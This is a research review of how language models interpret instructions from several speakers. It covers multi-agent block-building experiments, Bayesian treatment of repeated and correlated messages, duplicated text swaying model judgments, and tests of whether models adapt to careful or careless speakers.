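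The number of accurate details correlated only weakly with the score for the turn, at 0.06 with the weaker Builder and 0.07 with the stronger one. This may be partly due to how accuracy was measured. On a sample of ten games, GPT-4.1-mini judged that one of the trained Directors gave the right layer 90% of the time, while GPT-5.4-mini judged that it did so only 49% of the time.

A Director can also mislead the Builder while describing its view accurately. A large block looks small to a Director who sees only one end of it. If that Director asks for a small block, the instruction passes the Quality check, but the Builder places the wrong block. The Builder would have to compare what several Directors say to notice the problem.

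The test of Relation covered cases where a Director gave an instruction even though its wall was already complete. With GPT-5.4-mini, 82.1% of moves succeeded when the Builder followed a different Director, and 65.1% when it followed the one with the finished wall. With GPT-4.1-mini, success fell from 73.1% to 48.1%. Both drops are statistically significant (p ≈ 0.007 and 0.03), and they are the clearest harm in the study.

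The stronger Builder lost 17 points on average and the weaker one 25, which doesn't fit the claim that a listener's ability makes no difference here. But the losses varied a lot. With GPT-5.4-mini as the Directors, the weaker Builder lost only 2 points and the stronger one lost 27.

Legality is also a poor measure of harm in this test. A finished wall is already at the three-block height limit, so the Builder can't legally add to it. Yet over 70% of the placements that followed these instructions succeeded, so those blocks must have gone somewhere else, or an earlier removal must have made room for them. Removing a correct block from a finished wall is legal and counts as a success, even though it undoes good work.

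The Builder also chose which Director to follow. It may have followed the one with the finished wall mainly when the other instructions were also poor, so the irrelevant instruction may not have caused the whole drop. Giving the same Builder the same board with and without the irrelevant instruction would settle this.

### Padded and unclear instructions

For Quantity, the study uses message length as a proxy for padding. VanderHoeven and colleagues report that length was related to failure for the weaker Builder (p ≈ 0.007) but not for the stronger one (p ≈ 0.43), and conclude that a stronger listener copes better with padding. This is the prediction most relevant to a model given a padded prompt.

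The detailed results don't support that conclusion. With the weaker Builder, the correlation between message length and failure across all Directors was −0.074. Over the 1,346 moves in that comparison, this gives a p of about 0.007, so it is almost certainly the result the paper refers to. But the correlation is negative, so longer messages failed slightly less often. For individual Directors, the correlation varied in sign and was never significant. The correlation between length and the score for the turn was −0.008 for both Builders, which is practically zero.

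The evidence that padding is harmful comes mostly from the untrained Qwen3.5 9B, whose messages to the weaker Builder ran from 65 to 601 words, compared with 13 to 41 for GPT-5.4-mini. Its messages led to more failures, but they were also much less accurate than those of its trained versions, so length may not be the cause. Nath and colleagues compared 15 Director models and found no relationship between average message length and progress (a correlation of 0.05). A better test would add irrelevant sentences to an otherwise identical instruction.

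The Manner test used turns in which the same Director gave two instructions. The stronger Builder succeeded in 98.7% of removals without a double instruction and 98.9% with one. The weaker Builder succeeded in 100% and 98.1%, respectively. VanderHoeven and colleagues conclude that even older models are good at resolving ambiguity.

A success rate close to 100% makes it almost impossible to see a difference between the Builders. It is also suspiciously high, because the weaker Builder's removals succeeded only 52% of the time in the Relation test, even when it avoided the irrelevant Director. The moves in the Manner test must have been unusually easy or selected in some way.

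A difference could show up more easily in the scores for each turn. With a double instruction, the weaker Builder's average fell from 4.67 to 4.47, while the stronger one's rose from 4.45 to 4.50. These changes fit the prediction, but they differ by only 0.25 points, with a standard error of about 0.26, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Two instructions in one turn are also not very ambiguous. If a Director asks for a red block on the left and a blue block on the right, the Builder can do either and be correct. "Clear out the old drafts" is harder because one reading is wrong and acting on it may do damage. This test doesn't show how a listener would handle that kind of ambiguity.

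VanderHoeven and colleagues rank false instructions as the most severe fault, followed by irrelevant, padded and unclear ones. The ranking is plausible, but they tested each fault separately, with its own measure and selection of moves. The results are good evidence that irrelevant instructions cause trouble for both Builders, but they provide little evidence about whether a stronger listener recovers better from padding or ambiguity.

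### What prompting and exploration added

The same study tested whether prompting could make a model a better listener. It compared the Builder's standard prompt with the literal prompt and the pragmatic prompt based on Grice's maxims. The table gives the average change in completion, in percentage points, over 40 games per condition.

| Builder's prompt and tool | GPT-4.1-mini Directors, GPT-4.1-mini Builder | GPT-5.4-mini Directors, GPT-4.1-mini Builder | GPT-5.4-mini Directors, GPT-5.4-mini Builder |
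|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with tool | 5.8 | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| Literal, with tool | 6.4 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| Pragmatic, with tool | 8.7 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Standard, no tool | 1.4 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Literal, no tool | 2.3 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Pragmatic, no tool | −0.1 | 4.7 | 2.5 |

The pragmatic prompt did better than the standard one in all three teams when the Builder had the tool, and worse in all three when it didn't. Thinking about the Directors' intentions may help only if the Builder can check its guesses.

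The evidence for this is fairly weak. For the weaker Builder, VanderHoeven and colleagues made eight comparisons of the literal and pragmatic prompts with the standard prompt, and only one result reached p = 0.05. If the prompts had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would still be about one in three. When they reworded the prompts and tried them on six structures, one pragmatic version scored higher than its literal counterpart with the tool (6.8 points to 4.5), and another scored lower (4.8 to 9.3).

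The tool had a more reliable effect, increasing completion in all nine comparisons, seven of them by a statistically significant amount. VanderHoeven and colleagues describe it as machinery for pragmatic reasoning, because it lets the Builder explore different interpretations. But a Builder can submit whichever move scores highest without understanding why a Director said anything. The improvement mostly shows that feedback about the goal is useful, which is also why an agent that can run tests on its code needs to rely less on the wording of a request.

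The stronger Builder didn't make more progress overall. With the same GPT-5.4-mini Directors, GPT-5.4-mini gained an average of 5.4 points across the six conditions, while GPT-4.1-mini gained 6.1. Better Directors made more difference, since replacing GPT-4.1-mini Directors with GPT-5.4-mini ones raised the weaker Builder's average gain from 1.2 points to 4.9 without the tool. With the tool, it rose only from 7.0 to 7.4, perhaps because the tool already steered the Builder away from the worst instructions.

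### Training the speakers

The study trained only the Directors, so "stronger listener" here means a newer Builder model, which differs from the older one in many ways besides how it interprets instructions. Both Builders are also small models. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable and may recover from instructions that neither Builder could recover from. A third Builder, GPT-5.6-Luna, was newer still but did no better than GPT-5.4-mini when the agents had full information.

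VanderHoeven and colleagues trained open models as Directors using supervised fine-tuning, DPO, or IPO, a related method that also learns from preference pairs. The choices of a Builder with the exploration tool determined which messages were preferred, so the training favored messages that led to progress in the simulator, whether or not they were clearly worded.

Training made the messages much more accurate, but progress on the structures improved much less. On the ten-game sample, the share of details that GPT-4.1-mini judged correct rose from 57% for the original Qwen3.5 9B to 96% after IPO. With the stronger Builder, most differences in progress were too small to distinguish from chance. With the weaker one, supervised fine-tuning often made results slightly worse, and DPO raised them again when the Builder had the literal or pragmatic prompt. VanderHoeven and colleagues call DPO's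 gains "fragile". Some of the benefit may also come from Directors learning to sound like GPT-4.1-mini, which was both the source of the training messages and the weaker Builder.

Nath and colleagues found an even sharper contrast between message quality and team progress. They paired 15 Director models with a GPT-4o-mini Builder, which chose from up to five useful moves each turn. On a scale from 0 to 1, a language model rated the messages of the seven proprietary Directors at 0.64 on average and those of the eight open Directors at 0.50. But teams with proprietary Directors made less progress, scoring 0.39 against 0.53 for teams with open ones. Teams directed by Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, scored 0.63 on progress, while those directed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.29.

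The main reason seems to be that many proprietary models asked for too many removals. Each Director noticed mistakes that only it could see and asked the Builder to fix them, so the Builder spent its turns taking blocks away. The more a team's removals exceeded what the board required, the less progress it made (a correlation of −0.78 across the 15 models). Progress correlated much more strongly with whether the messages together gave the Builder enough information for a useful move (0.67) than with the quality of each message by itself. A listener with several speakers can therefore struggle even when every instruction is sensible, because it also has to decide which ones to act on first.

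### Whether models listen better than they speak

If models were better listeners than speakers, poor instructions would be the main weakness of teams like these. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) compared 14 models as speakers and listeners on matched tasks. As speakers, the models had to produce an appropriate answer, and as listeners they had to judge whether a given answer was appropriate.

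One task used stories such as "Jan's mother bought a pear and two bananas." The speaker chose between "the" and "a" in a sentence saying that Jan received one banana. "A banana" is right, because "the banana" would suggest there was only one. The listener saw a completed sentence and judged whether it was appropriate. Qwen3 14B was 56 percentage points more accurate as a listener than as a speaker, and Mistral 7B was 36 points more accurate. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word as speakers but were 14 and 18 points less accurate as listeners.

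In the other two tasks, some of the advantage in listening comes from easier questions. In one, models answered questions that contained a false assumption, similar to "How old is the current king of France?" On one dataset, Mistral 7B rejected the assumption in only 2% of its answers, but as a listener it judged over 30% of answers correctly when the prompt spelled out the false assumption. In the other task, a logic puzzle, the speaker had to name a color while the listener only had to answer true or false, so guessing would help the listener more.

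Sieker and Zarrieß also checked whether models that judged an item correctly also answered it well. The results varied by task and model. In one dataset, GPT-4o rejected 61% of the false assumptions when it had judged the matching answer correctly and 5% when it had not. On the stories about fruit, most models did no better as speakers on the items they had judged correctly, and many did worse. Judging a sentence is also a narrower skill than carrying out an instruction, since a Builder has to turn the words into a legal move on the right part of the board.

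*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) uses a task closer to following instructions. A speaker gives a clue to a number from 0 to 100 on a scale between two opposites, and the listener guesses the number. For 70 on a scale from hot to cold, one person gave the clue "early winter", and people's guesses averaged 76. The largest models guessed nearly as accurately as people.

Their clues were not as good. When people guessed from clues by Qwen3 32B, they were off by an average of 15.5 points, compared with 9.0 for clues written by people. The error fell to 14.2 when the model reasoned first, and to 11.6 when it also generated 32 candidate clues and favored those a listener would interpret correctly, as in the RSA model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because the researchers had picked the best human clue for each number.

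The same kind of reasoning didn't significantly improve the models' accuracy as listeners. One likely reason is that they were already too confident in a narrow range of numbers, so the extra reasoning could change little. Another is that large models may already consider what else the speaker could have said. Either would help explain why a pragmatic prompt alone did so little for the Builders.

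Qwen3 32B also understood its own clues much better than people understood them. It was off by 6.8 points when guessing from clues it had chosen with the RSA method, and by 9.9 when guessing from human clues. The speaker that Wang and colleagues trained was a far more extreme case, sending gibberish that only its own listener understood. Tests in which one model is both speaker and listener can therefore make its instructions look clearer than they would be to a person or a different model.

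## Repeated instructions and how much they should count

When several speakers give the same instruction, or one speaker gives it twice, the listener has to decide how much the repetition should count. Suppose a model has to send a client the final version of a contract, and drafts A and B are equally likely to be the final one. A colleague writes "Send A." Colleagues who name a draft are right three times in four, so the message favors A by 3 to 1 and raises the probability that A is the final version from 50% to 75%. Then a second message also names A.

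### What the second message adds

The listener should judge the second message in light of the first:

odds of A = prior odds × P(first|A)/P(first|B) × P(second|first, A)/P(second|first, B)

The last factor is what the second message adds. If the mail server delivered the same email twice, the copy would have arrived whichever draft was final, so the factor is 1 and A stays at 75%. If another colleague checked the files independently, the factor is 3 again, so the odds become 9 to 1 and the probability of A rises to 90%.

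Suppose instead that the second colleague copies the first with probability 0.8 and otherwise checks independently. This colleague will name A with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95 if A is final, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85 if B is. The factor is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, so the probability of A rises only to 77%. Disagreement would be much more informative than agreement. If this colleague names B, they can't have copied, so their message counts in full and brings the odds back to even.

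A rewording is harder to classify. If the first colleague adds "A is the right one," that claim rests on the same check as before, so it shouldn't make the model any surer that the colleague is right. But a rewording can clarify what a speaker meant. If the owner of the folder says "Clear out the old drafts" and then "Just get them out of the main folder," archiving becomes a more likely reading, because the intended reading has to fit both sentences.

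| Second message naming A | Factor | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1 | 75% |
| Rewording by the same colleague, if both wordings are clear | 1 | 75% |
| Colleague who copies with probability 0.8 | 1.12 | 77% |
| Independent colleague | 3 | 90% |

### Speakers who share a source

Two colleagues who have never spoken may still have read the same outdated spreadsheet. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate how much reports that share a source are worth. In their model, the source is right with some probability, and each report passes on what the source indicates, sometimes with an error. The chance that a single report is right is fixed at 65%, while the correlation between reports varies from 0, if they err independently, to 1, if they are always right or wrong together.

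The table shows the value of three agreeing reports from one source. The probabilities follow from their figures, assuming even prior odds.

| Correlation | Worth in independent reports | Probability after three reports | Limit with more reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 87% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 65% | 65% |

More reports can only make it clearer what the source indicated, so the limit is the reliability of the source itself. With a correlation of 0.3, three reports already get within one percentage point of that limit.

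Majority votes have a similar limit. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) considers N agents that are each right with probability p, where ρ is the average correlation between them. The variance of the share that are right is:

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ between agents is 0.3, ten agents have the same variance as 2.7 independent ones, and adding more agents can never raise that equivalent above 3.3. Agents in a team often have a lot in common. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three agents may provide much less independent information than their number suggests if they share a model family, a document collection or a tool.

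### Counting the prior twice

Listeners can also go wrong when the messages really are independent. In an appendix, VanderHoeven and colleagues combine several messages by multiplying the probabilities that the listener would reach after each one:

P(w|u₁, u₂, …) ∝ P(w|u₁) × P(w|u₂) × …

Each of these probabilities already includes the prior, so the formula counts the prior once for every message. Suppose the prior odds of A are 1 to 4, or 20%. Two independent messages that each favor A by 3 to 1 should give odds of 9 to 4, or 69%. Each message by itself gives odds of 3 to 4, or 43%. The formula multiplies these odds to get 9 to 16, or 36%, so the second message lowers the probability of A even though it supports A.

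The correct formula for two messages divides by the prior once:

P(w|u₁, u₂) ∝ P(w|u₁) × P(w|u₂) / P(w)

The mistake makes no difference when the prior odds are even, but otherwise it can make a listener more confident after hearing messages that contain no information. The message from the colleague who had never opened the folder left the probability of archiving at 0.7. By the faulty formula, two such messages would give odds of 0.49 to 0.09, or a probability of 0.84.

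Even the corrected formula requires the messages to be independent once the truth is known. VanderHoeven and colleagues apply theirs to a conversation in which the speakers confirm and correct one another, so the messages depend on each other as well as on the truth. They use the formula only to comment on a transcript, so it doesn't affect their experiments.

### When repetition is informative

Repeating an instruction helps when noise could garble each copy differently. Suppose someone orders chairs over a bad phone line, and what the listener hears favors "fifteen" over "fifty" by 3 to 1. If the caller says the number again and it still sounds like "fifteen" despite new noise, the odds become 9 to 1. Replaying a recording of the first attempt would leave them at 3 to 1.

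In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025) trained one network, the speaker, to describe an image in ten tokens and another, the listener, to pick out the image. The channel between them randomly hid some of the tokens. The speaker received feedback only on whether the listener chose correctly, not on which tokens were lost. It still learned to build enough redundancy into its messages that part of a message was enough. Typed prompts usually arrive intact, so such redundancy matters more for speech or for instructions that pass through several agents.

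Repetition can also be a sign of emphasis. Suppose 10% of requests are urgent, and people repeat 30% of the urgent ones and 5% of the others. A repeat then raises the probability of urgency from 10% to 40%. It doesn't help the model decide between deleting and archiving, unless people who want one repeat themselves more often than people who want the other. But it may be evidence of how bad a mistake would be. If the owner writes "Don't lose the signed copies" at the top and bottom of a message, losing them would probably be very bad, and the model should be more willing to ask before acting. If a program pastes the sentence into every message, the second copy isn't evidence of emphasis.

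A speaker may repeat an instruction as a reminder, as when a Director in the block-building task repeats one because the Builder followed someone else's. Under VanderHoeven and colleagues' theorem, this repeat isn't irrelevant, because the Builder hasn't carried out the instruction yet. A repeat can also be a second request. Deleting the same files twice does no extra harm, but a model that receives "Order ten chairs" twice could order twenty, so it should check before placing a second order.

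Repeating a prompt word for word can even help a model process it. Most language models process text in order, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. If a list comes before a question, the tokens in the list can't draw on the question. If the prompt is repeated, every token in the second copy can draw on the entire first copy, including the question.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested the effect of repeating the whole prompt on seven models from early 2025 or before. When the models answered without reasoning first, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly reduced it. One test asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt to the same length with periods didn't help, so the improvement came from the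 repeated words. When the models reasoned first, repetition improved accuracy in five tests, reduced it in one and tied in 22, perhaps because models often restate the request as they reason. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) had found that repeating only the question made no difference.

This benefit is consistent with giving a copy no weight as evidence. The model answers better because it has processed the same information more thoroughly.

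### How models respond to repeated claims

Models often do treat copies as evidence. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or other subject, then asked which value was right. One table came from a government agency and the other from a social media user. With one table each, most models favored the government's answer. The researchers then added support for the social media answer in three ways:

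| Support for the social media answer | Average shift in preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 |
| One user, with the table printed twice | 30.0 |
| Two users, named together above one table | 6.2 |

All 13 models favored the social media answer when its table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user. They responded mainly to how often the text appeared. A listener that counted sources would give the duplicate from one user no weight and treat the two versions with two users alike. The models had to choose between the answers without reasoning first, so models that can reason may do better.

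*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested whether small models show the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a claim as more true after seeing it before. Each model played a social media user and scrolled through five feeds of four posts, with one post appearing in every feed. It then rated the claim in that post and three new claims from 1 to 7. Repetition raised the truth rating by 0.98 points for Gemma 3 4B, 1.01 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.10 for Llama 3.1 8B, but had no significant effect on GPT-5-nano. Qwen also rated the repeated claims 1.18 points higher for importance, so it may have been responding to familiarity in general.

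The effect of repetition eventually stops growing. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked six small models a question and followed it with up to 1,000 copies of a sentence asserting a particular answer. Depending on the question, some models switched to that answer almost immediately, some switched after many copies, and some never did.

They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a model's preference between two answers approaches a limit as the number of copies grows. Attention, the part of the model that combines information from earlier tokens, takes a weighted average. Once copies make up nearly all the text, adding another hardly changes the average. By estimating the limit, they could predict with 80–86% average accuracy whether repeating the text 1,000 times would change an answer.

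Hu and colleagues conclude that repeated assertions do not act as accumulating evidence. This describes the models well once the effect of repetition levels off. Before that point, however, the copies had clearly accumulated some influence, because some of these models changed their answers only after many copies. A listener that counted copies correctly would not change its answer at all after the first one.

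Repeated text can also affect what an agent does. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that tended to repeat a tool call that had just failed. If the error message quoted the failed call, so that the call appeared twice, the model became about twice as likely to repeat it. An instruction not to repeat failed calls made no measurable difference. When each model always chose its most likely next token, replacing the quoted call with a description of the failure stopped the exact repeats in every model.

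### Making a model count copies once

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this on 2,976 problems with two sources and three reports from each. The prompt stated all the relevant probabilities, so the researchers could compare each model's answer with the exact one.

Without the extra instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right answer nearly every time. Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted, treating three reports from a source as worth 2.9 when they were worth one. Two older open models, Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, treated them as worth 3.4 and 5.5.

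The instruction was to use only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were fully dependent, this reduced Haiku's typical error (root mean square) from 18 percentage points to 3. When the reports were independent, it raised the error from 12 points to 21, because it made the model discard good evidence. Opus and Sol's error on independent reports rose from almost nothing to 21 points because they followed the instruction perfectly.

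A gentler instruction, that copies add nothing but separate reports from one source may add something, did practically no harm. But when the reports were fully dependent, it helped Haiku much less than the strict instruction did. People writing real prompts also seldom state how closely the reports are related. When Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words, Opus matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 problems and Sol in 435, while both matched it in all 998 when given the numbers. Opus was still fairly close, valuing a group of reports at 1.86 when the exact value was 1.70.

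In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, a prompt that told models to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. They therefore fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 1,500 conflicts. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, saw each conflict without repetition. The version in training, the student, saw it both with and without a repeated table and learned to match the teacher's probabilities in both cases:

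loss = 0.2 × KL(teacher, no repeat ‖ student, no repeat) + 0.8 × KL(teacher, no repeat ‖ student, repeat)

KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term preserves the model's original preferences, and the second trains it to ignore the repeat. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by 78–79% on source types absent from the training data. In a comparison between a government source and no source, the shift caused by repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, but the model's original preference for the government source also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5.

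This is good evidence that training can make a model less sensitive to copies. But the training pairs included no case where a second table came from an independent source and deserved extra weight, so a model trained this way might also learn to ignore real agreement between sources.

In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), each report comes with a record of its origin. The model should keep its prediction when a report only relays earlier evidence and change it when a report contains a new observation. According to Shao and colleagues, the method trains models toward the Bayesian answer. It requires an accurate record, and working out where reports came from is a separate problem.

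Removing duplicates before the model sees them is often simpler. Schuster and colleagues' result with two users named above one table suggests keeping a single copy of the text and listing everyone who supports it, which preserves the record of who agreed. However, a program that looks for identical text will miss paraphrases and won't detect that two differently worded reports came from the same spreadsheet.

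Patterns of agreement can reveal some of these hidden connections. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) looks for groups of agents whose answers are correlated and reduces the combined weight of their votes, without knowing the right answers. It builds on earlier work that detected copying between websites from the false values they shared. Shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers, since two careful colleagues working independently will often both be right.

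All these methods deal with claims about facts. None trains a model to tell whether a repeated instruction is an accidental copy, a reminder or a second request.

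## Whether models adjust to the speaker they are dealing with

In the contract example, the model already had information on how often its colleagues were right. A listener usually has to learn this from the results of relying on a particular speaker, and people learn it quickly. The evidence on language models comes mostly from one small study, in which some models identified one speaker as less reliable than another but hardly changed how often they asked for clarification.

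### Learning a speaker's reliability

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) uses a block-building game. An instruction might ask for a stack of three blue blocks and then for two more blocks to the left of it, without giving their color. The natural inference is that they are blue too. A careful speaker leaves out the color only when that inference is right, while a careless one doesn't check whether it is.

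The listener can keep a probability for each type of speaker and update it with Bayes' rule whenever feedback shows whether the inference was right:

P(type|feedback) ∝ P(feedback|type) × P(type)

Suppose the natural inference is right 95% of the time with a careful speaker and one third of the time with a careless one, and the listener starts with a probability of 0.8 that this speaker is careful. To interpret an incomplete instruction, it averages over the types:

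P(inference right) = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.83

The first inference is wrong. The products are 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for a careful speaker and 0.2 × 2/3 = 0.13 for a careless one, so the probability of a careful speaker falls to 0.23. The second inference is right, so the products are now 0.23 × 0.95 = 0.22 and 0.77 × 1/3 = 0.26, and the probability rises to 0.46. A third inference, also right, raises it to 0.71.

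| Feedback so far | Speaker is careful | Next inference is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Wrong | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Wrong, right | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Wrong, right, right | 0.71 | 0.77 |

A failure divides the odds that the speaker is careful by about 13, while a success multiplies them by only 2.85, so two successes don't make up for one failure. A success is weaker evidence because a careless speaker's omissions also sometimes work out.

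Feedback on a complete instruction should not change the listener's view of the speaker, since both types of speaker are equally reliable when they give every detail. The listener should therefore not rely on inferences from what a careless speaker leaves out, but should still trust what they say. It can also learn about the speaker by asking for the missing detail. If the answer is "blue", the inference would have been right.

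### The Build What I Mean test

Bila and colleagues turned the game into a benchmark called Build What I Mean. A model follows 20 instructions from each of two speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. Both give 8 complete instructions and 12 that omit the color or the number of blocks. With Pia, the missing detail always matches the structure the builder has just made. With Lisa, it matches in only 4 of the 12 cases. Bila and colleagues kept those four so that Lisa would not seem deliberately uncooperative.

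The model replies with the color and coordinates of each block, and then learns whether the structure was right. The whole history stays in the conversation, so the model can learn about each speaker. The model may ask one question per instruction, and another model answers the question briefly and correctly.

A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 5. If the natural inference is right with probability p, following it earns an average of 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points. Asking earns 10 − 5 = 5, as long as the model then builds correctly. So the model should ask when 20p − 10 < 5, or p < 0.75. The break-even formula from the example of the old logs gives the same figure.

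With Pia, p is 1 and following the inference is worth 10. With Lisa, p is 1/3 and following it is worth −3.3. Once a listener knows the speakers, it should ask about all 12 of Lisa's incomplete instructions and none of Pia's. A builder that never misplaced a block would earn the following scores:

| Strategy | Points with Pia | Points with Lisa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 200 | 40 | 240 |
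| Ask whenever a detail is missing | 140 | 140 | 280 |
| Ask only Lisa | 200 | 140 | 340 |

A real listener would score a little less than 340, since it must first find out which speakers are careless. The listener in the earlier example would begin by guessing, because 0.83 is above 0.75, and would start asking after the first failure.

### How three models played

The table gives the average number of questions asked of each speaker and the share of structures that were correct. The scores in the last column are calculated from those figures.

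| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% | 225 |

None of the models adjusted much to the speaker. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions, even after Lisa's omissions had misled it. Gemini asked about nearly every missing detail, although Pia's instructions never required it to. Claude asked Lisa one more question than Pia on average. However, the total of 168 questions implies only four sessions per model, so the difference is 38 questions against 34 and could easily be chance.

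Accuracy alone is misleading here. Gemini built more structures correctly than GPT-5.1 but lost so many points for asking questions that it finished with a lower score. All three models scored below 240, the score a faultless builder would get without asking any questions.

The models also made mistakes unrelated to when they asked questions. A builder that never asked any but otherwise made no mistakes would get 80% of the structures right, so GPT-5.1 must have lost some points for other reasons. Gemini got about one structure in seven wrong even though it asked about almost everything it needed to know.

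The models did respond to a penalty for asking questions. In a pilot test without one, they asked about almost every incomplete instruction, so Bila and colleagues added the penalty to make the test informative.

### What the confidence ratings showed

In a separate experiment, the same models could not ask questions but rated their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4. Each model played 30 sessions. For complete instructions, the average ratings were above 3.85 with both speakers. For incomplete ones, GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini's were 0.28 lower and Claude's were 0.1 lower. GPT-5.1 and Gemini therefore adjusted to Lisa correctly, with lower confidence when she left something out but high confidence when her instructions were complete.

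GPT-5.1 and Gemini also built differently for Lisa. GPT-5.1 followed the natural inference 98% of the time with Pia and 79% with Lisa, and Gemini's rate fell from 89% to 70%, while Claude's stayed at 92%. But guessing something else doesn't help. When Lisa's missing color didn't match the natural inference, it was one of four others, so each was right only one time in six, compared with one in three for the natural inference. When the missing number didn't match, the stack was one block taller or shorter, so each alternative was about as likely as the natural inference. The models could only have found out what Lisa meant by asking her, and this experiment didn't allow questions.

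At the end, all three models commented that Pia's instructions were easier to follow. However, they thought Lisa left out information more often, when each speaker did so 12 times. This mistake might help explain the pattern of questions. A model that thinks Lisa simply omits more details has no reason to treat her omissions differently from Pia's.

### How people adjust

The human data come from an earlier study in which 80 people played the same game. *The Dynamics of Pragmatics* (Mayn, 2026) describes that study in detail. With incomplete instructions, people's confidence rose over time with Pia and fell with Lisa. With complete instructions, their confidence didn't depend on the speaker. People could type a question but knew that nobody would answer it.

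Half of them, 40 people, asked at least one question anyway. They asked 297 questions about Lisa's instructions and 220 about Pia's, or 7.4 and 5.5 per person. They adjusted more than the models did but were still far from the ideal of 12 and 0. The comparison is loose, because people faced no penalty for asking and gained nothing from it.

Mayn also tested adaptation in a reference game like the one with the blue square and the blue circle. One simulated speaker always chose the most helpful word, while the other chose at random among the true ones. People's confidence again moved in different directions with the two speakers. Mayn modeled this by giving the listener a weight λ between 0 and 1:

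Speaker(u|w) = λ × Pragmatic speaker(u|w) + (1 − λ) × Literal speaker(u|w)

The listener starts with a range of plausible values for λ and updates their probabilities after each round, much as in the example with two types. Mayn fitted the model to 72 of the 97 people. Most of the others either took the words literally throughout or gave nearly the same response every time. The best fit for 37 of the 72 was a moderate initial trust in speakers and a fresh start with the second speaker. Many of the rest carried over some of what they had learned from the first speaker. People in the block-building game generally did the same, and so did Gemini, which continued to distrust Pia if it had met Lisa first.

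People did not follow Bayes' rule exactly. Suppose the speaker means a red triangle but has no word for "red". Either type of speaker would have to say "triangle", so learning that the speaker meant the red triangle gives no information about the speaker's type. People still became more confident after such rounds. Mayn suggests that they judged the speaker by whether their own interpretation was right, which takes less effort than working out what each type of speaker would have said.

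Knowing the speaker's type doesn't guarantee a good interpretation either. Mayn, Duff and colleagues (2025), in *People do not engage in ad-hoc reasoning about alternative messages*, told people that a simple program picked a true word at random. If the program can describe a green triangle as "green" or "triangle" but a green square only as "green", then "green" is twice as likely to mean the square. Most of the 79 people in the analysis rated the two objects equally likely. In the first half of the experiment, only one person consistently gave answers close to the correct two thirds. Making people list the words available for each object didn't help.

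Listeners can also be selective about what they discount. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, review an experiment in which people heard phrases such as "the tall cup". They normally found the tall cup sooner if there was also a short one, because they took "tall" to mark a contrast. This effect disappeared when the speaker mislabeled objects and the experimenters had said that the speaker had a language impairment. A later study found the same without the description, so the speaker's behavior was enough. In another experiment, Spanish listeners heard British speakers make grammatical errors. The listeners' brain responses suggested that they tried to repair errors that are unusual for English speakers, but not typical ones.

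Wu and Cai represent a speaker's reliability with another weight, the probability that the words follow from the intended meaning instead of being random. When this weight is low, the listener relies more on what it expected the speaker to mean. But if the listener also thinks the speaker knows nothing about the subject, the listener has no useful expectation to rely on, so discounting the words can at best leave it undecided.

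### Between noticing and acting

People's behavior can also be inconsistent with their stated judgments. Participants in one of Mayn's experiments rated ChatGPT's ability to choose helpful messages very highly, but they were less likely to look for an implied meaning in its messages than in those of another adult.

For the models, part of the gap could come from how Bila and colleagues measured it. The ratings and the questions came from different sessions, and being asked for a rating may prompt a model to consider how reliable the speaker is. A model that always asks also never gets feedback that a guess was wrong. To learn that Lisa is careless, it would have to compare each answer with what it would otherwise have assumed. This could partly explain the gap for Gemini and Claude, but not for GPT-5.1, which kept guessing and kept getting feedback that it was wrong.

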